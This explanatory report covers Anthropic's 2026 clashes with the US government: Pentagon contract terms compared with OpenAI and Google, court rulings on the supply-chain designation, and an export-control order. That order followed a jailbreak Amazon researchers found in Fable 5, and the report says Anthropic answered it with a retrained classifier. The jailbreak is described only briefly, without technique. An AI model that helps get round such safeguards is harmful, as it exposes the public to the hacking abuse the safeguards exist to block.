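OpenAI published the main passages of its contract, while Google's terms come from press reports. The table compares both companies' terms with those Anthropic wanted to keep.

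| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **General permission** | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose | Most uses, with two exceptions |
| **Surveillance of Americans** | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data | Says the model should not be used for mass surveillance | No mass surveillance |
| **Autonomous weapons** | Can't direct them where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | Says the model should not be used for them without appropriate human oversight | No fully autonomous weapons, except for missile defense and similar uses |
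| **Technical safeguards** | OpenAI runs its own in the cloud | Google must help change them on request | Can't block anything on classified systems |

OpenAI's first version barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, consistent with existing law. Critics objected, and Sam Altman negotiated additions within days. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) gives the new wording, which covers commercially acquired personal data, the gap Amodei had described. It also reports the Pentagon's assurance that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), won't use the service without a new agreement. These are substantial improvements, but they apply only to "deliberate" or "intentional" surveillance, and Anthropic had warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. In The Intercept's (2026) view,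 OpenAI's muddled messages that week raised further doubts about how far it would go for the government.

The weapons clause is weaker because it restricts OpenAI's models only where another rule already requires human control, and the Pentagon writes the most important of those rules. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so later changes won't loosen it. The published wording cites the weapons directive by date but doesn't explicitly exclude later versions.

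OpenAI relies more on technology. It supplies its models only through the cloud, runs and updates its own safety filters, and keeps staff with security clearances involved. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself. That argument is reasonable for a drone that has lost its connection but weaker for one that still has a data link. If the filters work as OpenAI describes, it can detect and block misuse in a way Anthropic never could on classified networks, so its contract would have weaker promises but stronger enforcement.

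Trump's June memorandum makes that arrangement look precarious. It directs national security agencies to ensure that no company can block the use of an AI system the agencies depend on, and a filter that rejects a military request blocks that use.

Google gave up more. According to Tom's Hardware, it has to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) quoted Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, as saying that Google "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Google and OpenAI both say they share Anthropic's two red lines. Judging by the available wording, OpenAI's contract protects the surveillance limit fairly well but the weapons limit poorly, and Google's does little to protect either.

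Hegseth accepted from Altman what he had refused Amodei, which made many observers suspicious. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* describes their worry that OpenAI's safeguards were weaker or even "completely toothless". In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater". OpenAI told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk, and asked it to offer every lab the same terms.

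### Protests by staff

On the day Amodei refused, employees of OpenAI and Google published an open letter supporting his position. They wrote that the Pentagon was trying to get their companies to agree to what Anthropic had rejected, and that it was "trying to divide each company" (Fortune, 2026). Some Anthropic engineers were uneasy about working with the Pentagon at all, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

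Two months later, more than 560 Google employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse a classified deal. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that news of the deal came out within hours of their letter. Management told staff that Google "proudly" works with the military.

In 2018, staff protests were enough to make Google end its work on Project Maven. By 2026, the company could say that its competitors had accepted the same clause and that refusing carried legal and business risks, as Anthropic's treatment had just shown. The protests may still have had a small effect. In February, Google left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review.

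### What a refusal achieves

A lab's refusal does not stop the government if another lab will supply the same service, and it might make things worse. Insiders told Axios in March that Claude was far better for warfare than its competitors and that other labs would need months to come close. If Anthropic was right that even Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, a weaker model would be more dangerous in the same role.

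Anthropic did gain a few months. The Pentagon was still using Claude in late April, including in the war with Iran, and the old limits stayed in the contracts. In June, the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). The gain was small, especially if the Pentagon was truthful in saying it wanted neither of the forbidden uses.

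The refusal probably also improved OpenAI's contract. Altman added the passage on purchased data after a week in which Amodei had drawn wide attention to that gap and critics were comparing the two companies. The improvement didn't extend to Google, which signed a more permissive agreement eight weeks later.

The effect on government policy is harder to judge. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* points to the June memorandum's ban on "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", which the administration's earlier directives lacked. But the ban doesn't cover the lawful surveillance that worried Amodei. The memorandum also requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, so it will be harder for the next lab to insist on use limits. Rozenshtein and several senators wanted Congress to settle the matter by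 law, but as of late April it was far from doing so.

Amodei defends building frontier AI partly on the ground that others will build it anyway, yet he refused the Pentagon even though others would supply it. The two positions can be reconciled because a lab that stays out of the race loses its influence over how AI develops, whereas one that refuses a particular use keeps its models, its researchers and most of its customers. Some people would also say that helping with mass surveillance is wrong even if someone else will do it. But a lab that applies this reasoning to weapons has to explain why it doesn't also apply to building dangerous models.

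Whether the Pentagon can replace one lab also depends on what the other labs do. Each could reason that refusing alone would change nothing, but this was true only because the others were willing to sign. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had all insisted on the two limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, use weaker models or compel a supplier under a law that might not allow it. The staff who wrote the open letter understood this. Their employers claimed to share the same red lines but negotiated separately, and the Pentagon needed only one of them to agree in order to replace Anthropic.

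## What the courts decided about the blacklisting

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, 2026. It needed both because the Pentagon had blacklisted it under two laws, and Congress lets only one court review decisions under the newer law. Anthropic won in San Francisco in August and lost in Washington in September. As a result, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and out of the work contractors do for it, but it may not order contractors to stop doing other business with Anthropic.

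### Two laws and two courts

Congress passed the older law, section 3252 of title 10, in 2010 because it worried that enemies could use the global technology industry to slip counterfeit parts or malicious code into military systems. The newer law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Hegseth invoked both on March 3.

| | 2010 law | 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| **Who might cause harm** | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
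| **What they might do** | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| **What officials must find** | Exclusion is necessary, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| **Who must hear about it** | Committees of Congress, before the exclusion | The supplier, before the exclusion unless the need is urgent |
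| **Who reviews it** | An ordinary federal trial court | Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
| **Result for Anthropic** | Won, August 27 | Lost 2–1, September 25 |

Anthropic challenged the 2010 designation in San Francisco, together with Trump's order to all federal agencies and Hegseth's post about contractors. Judge Rita Lin heard that case.

### San Francisco: punishment for speech

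Lin issued a preliminary injunction on March 26, blocking all three measures while the case continued. Her order still allowed the Pentagon to stop using Claude and switch to other suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit but did not ask for an emergency stay. The two sides later agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

On August 27 Lin decided the case without a trial because the important facts were not in dispute. To prove unlawful retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's measures would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that Anthropic's speech was a substantial motive for those measures. The government could still win by showing that it would have taken the same measures without that speech.

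The best evidence of motive came from the government's own documents. In a March 2 memo, Emil Michael listed the reasons Anthropic's "risk level" had risen, including that the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. Anthropic's two limits had been in place for about two years, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no record of a supply-chain concern before the dispute became public.

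The government replied that Anthropic's refusal would have led to the same result even if the company had kept quiet. Lin rejected this partly because the government argued in another filing that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever its contract said. She reasoned that if officials feared this, signing the contract would not have spared the company. That doesn't quite follow, since officials might have worried less about a supplier that had accepted their terms. But the government had to prove that it would have acted anyway, and it had little evidence from before the dispute.

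The government also argued that it was acting as a customer, since courts give agencies more freedom to react to a contractor's speech than to an ordinary citizen's. Lin held that this more lenient test didn't apply, because a customer can cancel its own contracts but can't forbid other companies to trade with the supplier. She added that the government would lose even under that test. When she asked whether officials could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, the government's lawyer was reluctant to answer yes or no.

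Lin also ruled that Anthropic didn't fit the 2010 law's definition of a risk. She wrote that the definition is aimed at "covert acts or hacks", and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. By then the government had largely abandoned its technical case. On March 17 Michael told the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In a second declaration a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions of the model. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and argued instead that it could not trust the company.

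The Pentagon also failed to follow the required procedures fully. Hegseth had to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered, but he mentioned none in his six identical letters to committees. The Pentagon's regulations call for a risk assessment by its intelligence chief. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract, and finished it one business day after Hegseth had announced the result.

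Anthropic won only part of its case. Lin rejected its claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers, and she ruled against the company on one claim involving agencies such as NASA that had taken only interim steps.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, criticized the ruling the next day. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) agreed that invoking national security should not end judicial review. But he thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". That uncertainty is a good reason to change suppliers, which Lin allowed, but a weaker reason to tell every defense contractor to stop dealing with the company.

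### Washington: a broader law

In the Washington case, the D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend the 2018 exclusion while it considered Anthropic's challenge. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. The exclusion therefore stayed in force throughout, even though Lin's injunction had lifted the other label.

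Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic, including one from 149 former judges and another from employees of OpenAI and Google. One brief, from Thayer, supported the Pentagon. The appeals court judges were skeptical of Anthropic's case at the hearing in May, where Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

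In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), D.C. Circuit Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, upheld the exclusion. The decision depends mostly on the word "manipulate". Katsas read the 2018 law to cover the risk that anyone might manipulate a product so that it fails to do what the government wants, whether or not they mean harm. He wrote that he had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes this passage and others.

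On that reading, the Pentagon didn't need to show a plan for sabotage. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and Katsas noted that government users had run into such refusals more than once. A recent dispute over a military operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Anthropic answered that it has no back door or "kill switch". Katsas replied that Anthropic shapes every new version of Claude through training, and that the Pentagon can't be expected to use models "trapped in amber".

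Lin had looked at much the same evidence and found it weak. The refusals she discussed were at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had worked to fix them. Amodei had also told officials he had no objection to the operation. These facts matter much more if the government has to show a risk of sabotage than if it only has to show that Claude might not do what the Pentagon asks.

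Katsas also rejected Anthropic's other arguments:

- **Free speech.** He agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety is protected, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term it considered essential.
- **Notice.** The Pentagon had claimed urgency and acted before hearing from Anthropic. It sent its supporting materials on March 19, considered the company's response and refused on June 3 to change its mind. Katsas held that the need for speed justified this order of events under the Constitution, and that any breach of the 2018 law's notice rule had done no harm.
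- **Less intrusive measures.** Hegseth could make "a clean break" and did not have to examine every contractor's possible uses of Claude.

### The dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, thought the majority had misread "manipulate". The word comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she took it to mean something similarly deceptive and hostile. In her view, the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

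The majority has a decent textual argument. Congress wrote "an adversary" in 2010 and "any person" in 2018, which suggests it wanted the newer law to reach further. But "any person" only covers who can pose a risk, and Henderson's point was about what that person must do. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, adds that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress's statements describe different threats.

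A bigger problem is that the majority's definition seems to fit every AI lab, since they all train their models to refuse some requests and replace old versions with new ones. If that is enough to make a supplier a risk, the law gives officials little guidance on which suppliers to exclude, and they can choose the one that displeased them. The requirement to consider less intrusive measures might have limited this power, but the majority let Hegseth satisfy it easily.

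### How both rulings can stand

Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the 2010 law, because its definition is narrower than the 2018 law's. Her decision couldn't control his, since Congress gave cases under the 2018 law to his court alone. The rulings are therefore consistent on what the two statutes mean.

The two rulings are harder to reconcile on the Constitution. Lin found that the government acted because of Anthropic's speech, while Katsas found that it acted because of the refusal. Formally, they were judging different measures, and an official can have a bad motive for one and a good motive for another. But Hegseth signed both designations on the same day, and both rested largely on Michael's account of the company, so it is hard to believe that his motives for them differed.

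The courts also disagreed about urgency. Lin saw no reason why the Pentagon couldn't have heard from Anthropic first. She relied partly on a ruling the D.C. Circuit had made nine days earlier in favor of Hesai, a company the Pentagon had labeled a "Chinese military company". The court required advance notice because the government had not shown a particular need for speed.

### What the exclusion covers now

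The Pentagon said in September that the label remained in force. That is true of the 2018 exclusion, which lets the Pentagon refuse to buy from Anthropic and bar its contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor on Pentagon work. Lin set aside the 2010 designation and held that Hegseth's wider boycott was unlawful. The government had already conceded that no statute authorized the boycott.

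Contractors can therefore use Claude for their other customers. In the San Francisco case, the government said they could even use it under a general license to write software for a national security system, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. But that assurance was about the 2010 designation, so a contractor can't safely assume it also applies to the 2018 exclusion.

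The uncertainty may hurt Anthropic more than the exclusion. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, attorneys at the firm Blank Rome advise contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A company with both Pentagon and private clients could find it harder to keep Claude out of its Pentagon work than to switch to another model. The trade group CCIA complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision increases uncertainty for contractors generally.

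### Appeals and talks

On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to have either the same three judges or all its active judges reconsider the ruling. Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even when there is no sign of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argued that the ruling conflicts with earlier Supreme Court and D.C. Circuit decisions. Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary and CIA director, was among those who urged the full court to take the case, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

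The petition was still undecided on November 20. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are not much to base a forecast on, but they show that the full court is willing to step in. If the full court declines, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

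The government has kept working with Anthropic despite calling it a risk. Anthropic briefed several agencies on its Mythos model before announcing it in April. Amodei met White House officials on April 17 to discuss working together on it, and news reports said the NSA, a Pentagon agency, had begun deploying it. When Lin ruled in late August, the government was still discussing Mythos with Anthropic. She took this as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage. The continued cooperation may also show that a useful enough model gives its maker some protection that the courts do not.

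### What a refusal may lawfully cost

Neither court questioned that an American lab may refuse to sell to the military on the military's terms, and neither ordered Anthropic to drop its limits. The threat to compel the company under the Defense Production Act never came before a judge.

The government may respond to a lab's refusal by buying from someone else, which even Lin called undisputed. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, it may also exclude the lab from all Pentagon work, including work through contractors, and publicly call it a security risk. The 2018 law gives this power to agency heads generally, so other departments could make the same finding about their own purchases. Anthropic can afford to lose its Pentagon contracts, but a lab that earned a third of its income from the government would find it much harder to refuse.

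Officials may not forbid private companies to deal with the lab on unrelated business or punish the lab for criticizing them. Both courts accepted that the criticism was protected speech. But a lab has to prove why officials acted, and Anthropic's evidence was unusually good because Trump and Hegseth had published their insults and Michael had complained about the press in an official memo. A more careful official would mention only the rejected contract term. The court in Washington found that explanation sufficient even with the insults on record.

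The Washington ruling also affects a lab's control over the values it trains into its models. Katsas counted training itself among the ways Anthropic "manipulates" Claude. The values a lab trains into its model can therefore help justify excluding it, even though the lab may have good legal arguments against an order to retrain the model.

OpenAI is even more exposed to this argument, because its cloud filters can deny a function while the Pentagon is using its models. The Pentagon has agreed to those filters and has not called OpenAI a risk. But if the two have a dispute, OpenAI would have little protection under the majority's reading of the 2018 law.

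## The June 2026 order to cut off foreign users

While the D.C. Circuit was considering the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, the Commerce Department used export controls against the company's newest models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. On June 12 the department barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using them without a licence. The company couldn't quickly tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone until July 1.

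Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Only a small number of trusted organizations could use it, for defense against hackers. Fable 5 was the public version, with safeguards meant to block dangerous hacking work. If those safeguards failed badly enough, any customer could have used something close to Mythos 5.

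### Who raised the alarm

Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners and major investors, raised the alarm. Its researchers found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and shared it with Anthropic first, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026).

On June 11 Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the jailbreak on a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was already dealing with Mythos because hackers might use it against the financial system, as Fortune (2026) reported. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about other labs' models too. By the next morning at least five more companies had called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

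A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified officials several times that Fable 5 was coming and that nobody had objected. But some officials were already suspicious of Anthropic. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organization with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the case involved a global telecom company, and that Anthropic had withdrawn the access without being threatened.

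Accounts of how much warning Anthropic got also differ. Digital Today, citing Politico, reports that officials asked Anthropic to take the models down itself in the day before the order, and that it refused. Anthropic's side says the government called at 1 p.m. on June 12, gave it 90 minutes and didn't explain the threat. Both accounts may be true, since officials had spent hours that morning trying to persuade the company. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

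The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access. Amodei realized that the order meant taking the models offline and called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that night. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, a US official told Axios (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026).

### How Anthropic got the models back

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that weekend. According to the official cited by Axios, the company wanted to show that it had already solved the problem, but the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) told it that the changes weren't good enough.

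Anthropic then trained a better classifier, a smaller AI system that checks users' requests and the model's answers. The company says the new classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also interrupts harmless programming work more often than before.

On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, as Quartz (2026) reported. The exemption covered foreign employees at those organizations and at Anthropic. Fable 5 stayed offline until July 1, the day after the department lifted all the controls.

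Anthropic made four commitments as part of the settlement:

- Government evaluators get early access to models that push the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
- Anthropic tells officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It provides staff and computing power for joint security research.
- It helps write a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

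The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to the commitments, which the company presented partly as a continuation of almost two years of joint testing. None of the commitments formally gives officials a veto over releases, but officials had little need for one. In the June 26 letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed, and to change the list of approved users "at any time".

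Anthropic kept the same division between the two versions on September 1, when it made Fable 5.1 generally available and released Mythos 5.1 only to vetted partners, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported.

### How one letter reached every foreign user

No law lets the government recall an AI model because it is unsafe. Officials got much the same result by combining several parts of export law.

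1. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of sensitive civilian technology. One provision allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
2. The department's regulations let it inform a single company that it needs a licence for a particular item. Lawyers call this an is-informed letter. The ground Lutnick used is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia.
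3. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it. This is the "deemed export" rule, and under it a Canadian engineer in San Francisco may need a licence to see what an American at the next desk sees freely.
4. Lutnick's letter treated access to a model over the internet as a release of controlled technology. He required a licence for access by any foreign person anywhere.

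Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) reports that Lutnick cited these laws but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, and that he threatened civil and criminal penalties.

The procedure is quick because few people have to agree. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they don't have to approve an is-informed letter. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the rules didn't require one (S&P Global, 2026).

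*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Mayer Brown, sets out several weak points in the government's legal theory. The 2018 law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, and Lutnick didn't identify the item in his letter. The order also contradicts BIS's earlier advice on remote access, which covered software as well as rented computing power. The pending bill on remote access suggests that many members of Congress thought the agency didn't have this power yet. The rule on military intelligence applies to particular countries, while the order covered every foreigner, including British and Canadian users.

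The deemed-export rule is also an awkward fit for Fable 5. A foreign engineer who studies a blueprint can take the knowledge home, but someone who asks Fable 5 a question doesn't learn how to build it. The government's best answer is that the user may still get something dangerous, such as a working attack on a bank's software. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS may have been worried about such outputs and may not have meant to claim power over AI models in general. Tech Policy Press notes that it is still debatable whether existing law supports extending the rule this way.

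On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick to ask, among many other questions, whether he had followed the public notice process that the 2018 law sets out for emerging technologies, and whether other models had the same abilities (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had already sued to overturn the order. The department lifted the controls 18 days after imposing them, which gave the customer most of what it was asking for.

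Even a strong legal case would have helped Anthropic little in the short run. In March a judge took 17 days to suspend the measures that followed the company's dispute with the Pentagon, which was fast for a federal court. A lab that sued over an order like Lutnick's would have to keep its model away from foreigners in the meantime or risk prosecution. Negotiating was about as quick and less likely to anger the officials who had to approve the model's return.

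### Whether the order was justified

David Sacks, then advising the White House on AI, defended the order as a safety measure taken reluctantly. He said that a trusted partner had found the jailbreak and that Amodei had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model (Fortune, 2026). A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

Officials had good reason to worry about hacking. In late 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent to attack roughly 30 organizations, with the AI doing an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported fears that Beijing might copy Mythos if it got access. One official answered the complaint that every model can be jailbroken by telling Axios that other models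 didn't reach the level that made Mythos a threat. This distinction is sensible because jailbreaking a model gives someone only the abilities that model has.

But the reported jailbreak doesn't seem to have reached those abilities. Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models and found that many could identify the same software flaws. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could match the most serious result in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. More than 170 technology executives signed an open letter warning that the order deprived defenders of their strongest tools, according to DW.

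Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic or people it consulted, and the company had an interest in playing down the flaw. The government has offered less evidence. Kessler told Congress that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", but when members pressed him about the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. Anthropic says CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the fix and agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see why the model had to stay offline for almost three weeks.

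Banning foreign users was also an odd remedy for a jailbreak, since an American criminal could use the jailbreak just as easily. The ban makes sense only as a way to get the whole product withdrawn, which is what Lutnick reportedly said he wanted. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every lab would essentially stop all new releases.

Some people suspected that the administration was punishing a critic. *Is Trump using national security as excuse to punish Anthropic?* (Combs, 2026) raised the question three days after the order. Officials sounded resentful. One told Axios, "They screwed us", and others complained that Anthropic had consulted a cybersecurity expert they considered a "radical Democrat". A source familiar with the administration's thinking said that if Anthropic couldn't make its models impossible to jailbreak, the solution might be a change of attitude that left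 everyone feeling "safe, secure and happy".

Amazon's role is hard to explain if the order was meant as punishment, though. Amazon, which raised the alarm, is an investor in Anthropic, and Bessent, who took Jassy's call, had been working to repair relations with Anthropic. A White House official also said that the Pentagon dispute was completely unrelated. If the administration had mainly wanted to hurt Anthropic, it could have left the controls in place for much longer.

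In an interview that Axios (2026) published on June 19, Trump was asked whether he saw Anthropic or Amodei as a threat to national security. He replied, "Well, not now, but a week ago, maybe." He had met Amodei at that week's G7 summit in France and found him "nice" and "smart", and he praised the company for responding quickly. He didn't rule out using the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth had threatened to use in February, but said he wasn't sure he would have to. He also didn't want to shut Anthropic down, because the United States was beating China "by a lot".

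Fable 5 was still offline when Trump said this, and the department didn't lift the controls for another 11 days. So his opinion of the threat had changed before the government was satisfied with the fix. This is partly reasonable, because a regulator can trust a company more once it starts to cooperate. But it also suggests part of the original problem was how Anthropic behaved towards officials.

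The evidence best fits the view that officials overreacted. They had good reason to want a short pause while they checked Amazon's report, but much less reason to impose a worldwide ban before showing Anthropic their evidence. Irritation with the company probably made them quicker to impose the ban.

### A power Anthropic had asked for

Anthropic did not object in principle to the government blocking a release. Earlier in June, Amodei had called for mandatory testing, with power for the government to block or reverse a release if outside assessments found unacceptable risks. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* notes that this proposal closely resembled what followed. On June 12, the company objected that the government had acted outside any transparent process set by law.

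On this view, the public can still be safer even if a lab loses some control over its releases (premise 2). Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI told Axios that regulation should never come from industry, for the same reason that players don't referee their own matches. But a regulator needs rules, and in June neither Anthropic nor its competitors could have known in advance what would count as a violation.

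Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads Georgetown's CSET, proposed a technically capable agency that would assess the strongest models inside each company, perhaps every quarter. She thinks pre-release checks will tend to be rushed because companies are eager to launch. Her proposal would also cover models that a lab uses only internally, which could still leak or be misused.

The June order restricted internal use, but this did little for safety. It barred Anthropic's foreign employees from both models for two weeks, whatever they were working on. A lab can't easily study its most capable model if the government excludes some of its researchers because of their nationality.

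Kessler told Congress that he expected more rules on frontier releases. For now, he pointed to a June 2 executive order that invites labs to show new models to the government up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary, but he added that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take part.

### What foreign users lost

Most foreign customers lost a product they had used for three days, but could still use Anthropic's older models. For businesses, the harder part was finding every program that used Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, another law firm's alert, advised them to check their coding tools, sales platforms and automated agents, since any of these might send requests to the models without the user choosing to.

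Cyber defenders had more to lose from the ban. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that it covered those working for America's international partners. They were also among the last to regain access to Mythos. The organizations Lutnick approved on June 26 were American, and when he lifted the controls, Anthropic was still working with the government to expand access to its foreign partners.

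Britain lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else, even though its AI Security Institute had helped Anthropic test the model's safeguards before the launch. Keir Starmer's government lobbied for an exemption, but City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that a source had told the *Telegraph* there was "zero chance" of one. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, said the cut-off showed why the country needed more AI capability of its own.

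The European Commission said that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*, 2026). The Commission had proposed measures to reduce dependence on foreign technology ten days earlier. DigiconAsia reports that the shutdown strengthened officials who wanted binding rules. Politicians from Gabriel Attal in the French center to Geert Wilders on the Dutch far right joined the calls for AI sovereignty, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026).

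Emmanuel Macron raised the cutoff at the G7 summit he was hosting. Newsday reported that he warned American AI companies could lose value if they switched access off like a light, and that he promised more money for French AI. He, other leaders and the heads of the labs explored giving "trusted partners" access to the best models (Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models*, 2026). These partners might be countries or companies, according to The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*.

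### Whether allies can build their own

European experts agreed that the shutdown was a warning but disagreed on how to respond. The Decoder pointed out that Europe's AI companies have fallen behind and that Europe lacks large data centers and the electricity to run them.

In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), of the University of Surrey in Britain, examine how much independence is possible. They argue that frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defense and that the June order turned a theoretical risk of dependence into a demonstrated one. But they don't think most countries can respond by training their own frontier models. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for such systems, and the cost of staying at the frontier multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. At those rates, a government that could just afford a frontier model today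 would need 8 to 43 times as much money in three years.

More countries can run models on their own computers, under their own rules. If a government has a copy of a model in its own data center, nobody in Washington can switch it off. The Pentagon has this advantage with Claude on its classified networks. However, an American company that gave a foreign government a copy of its model would literally be exporting it, so it might need a licence.

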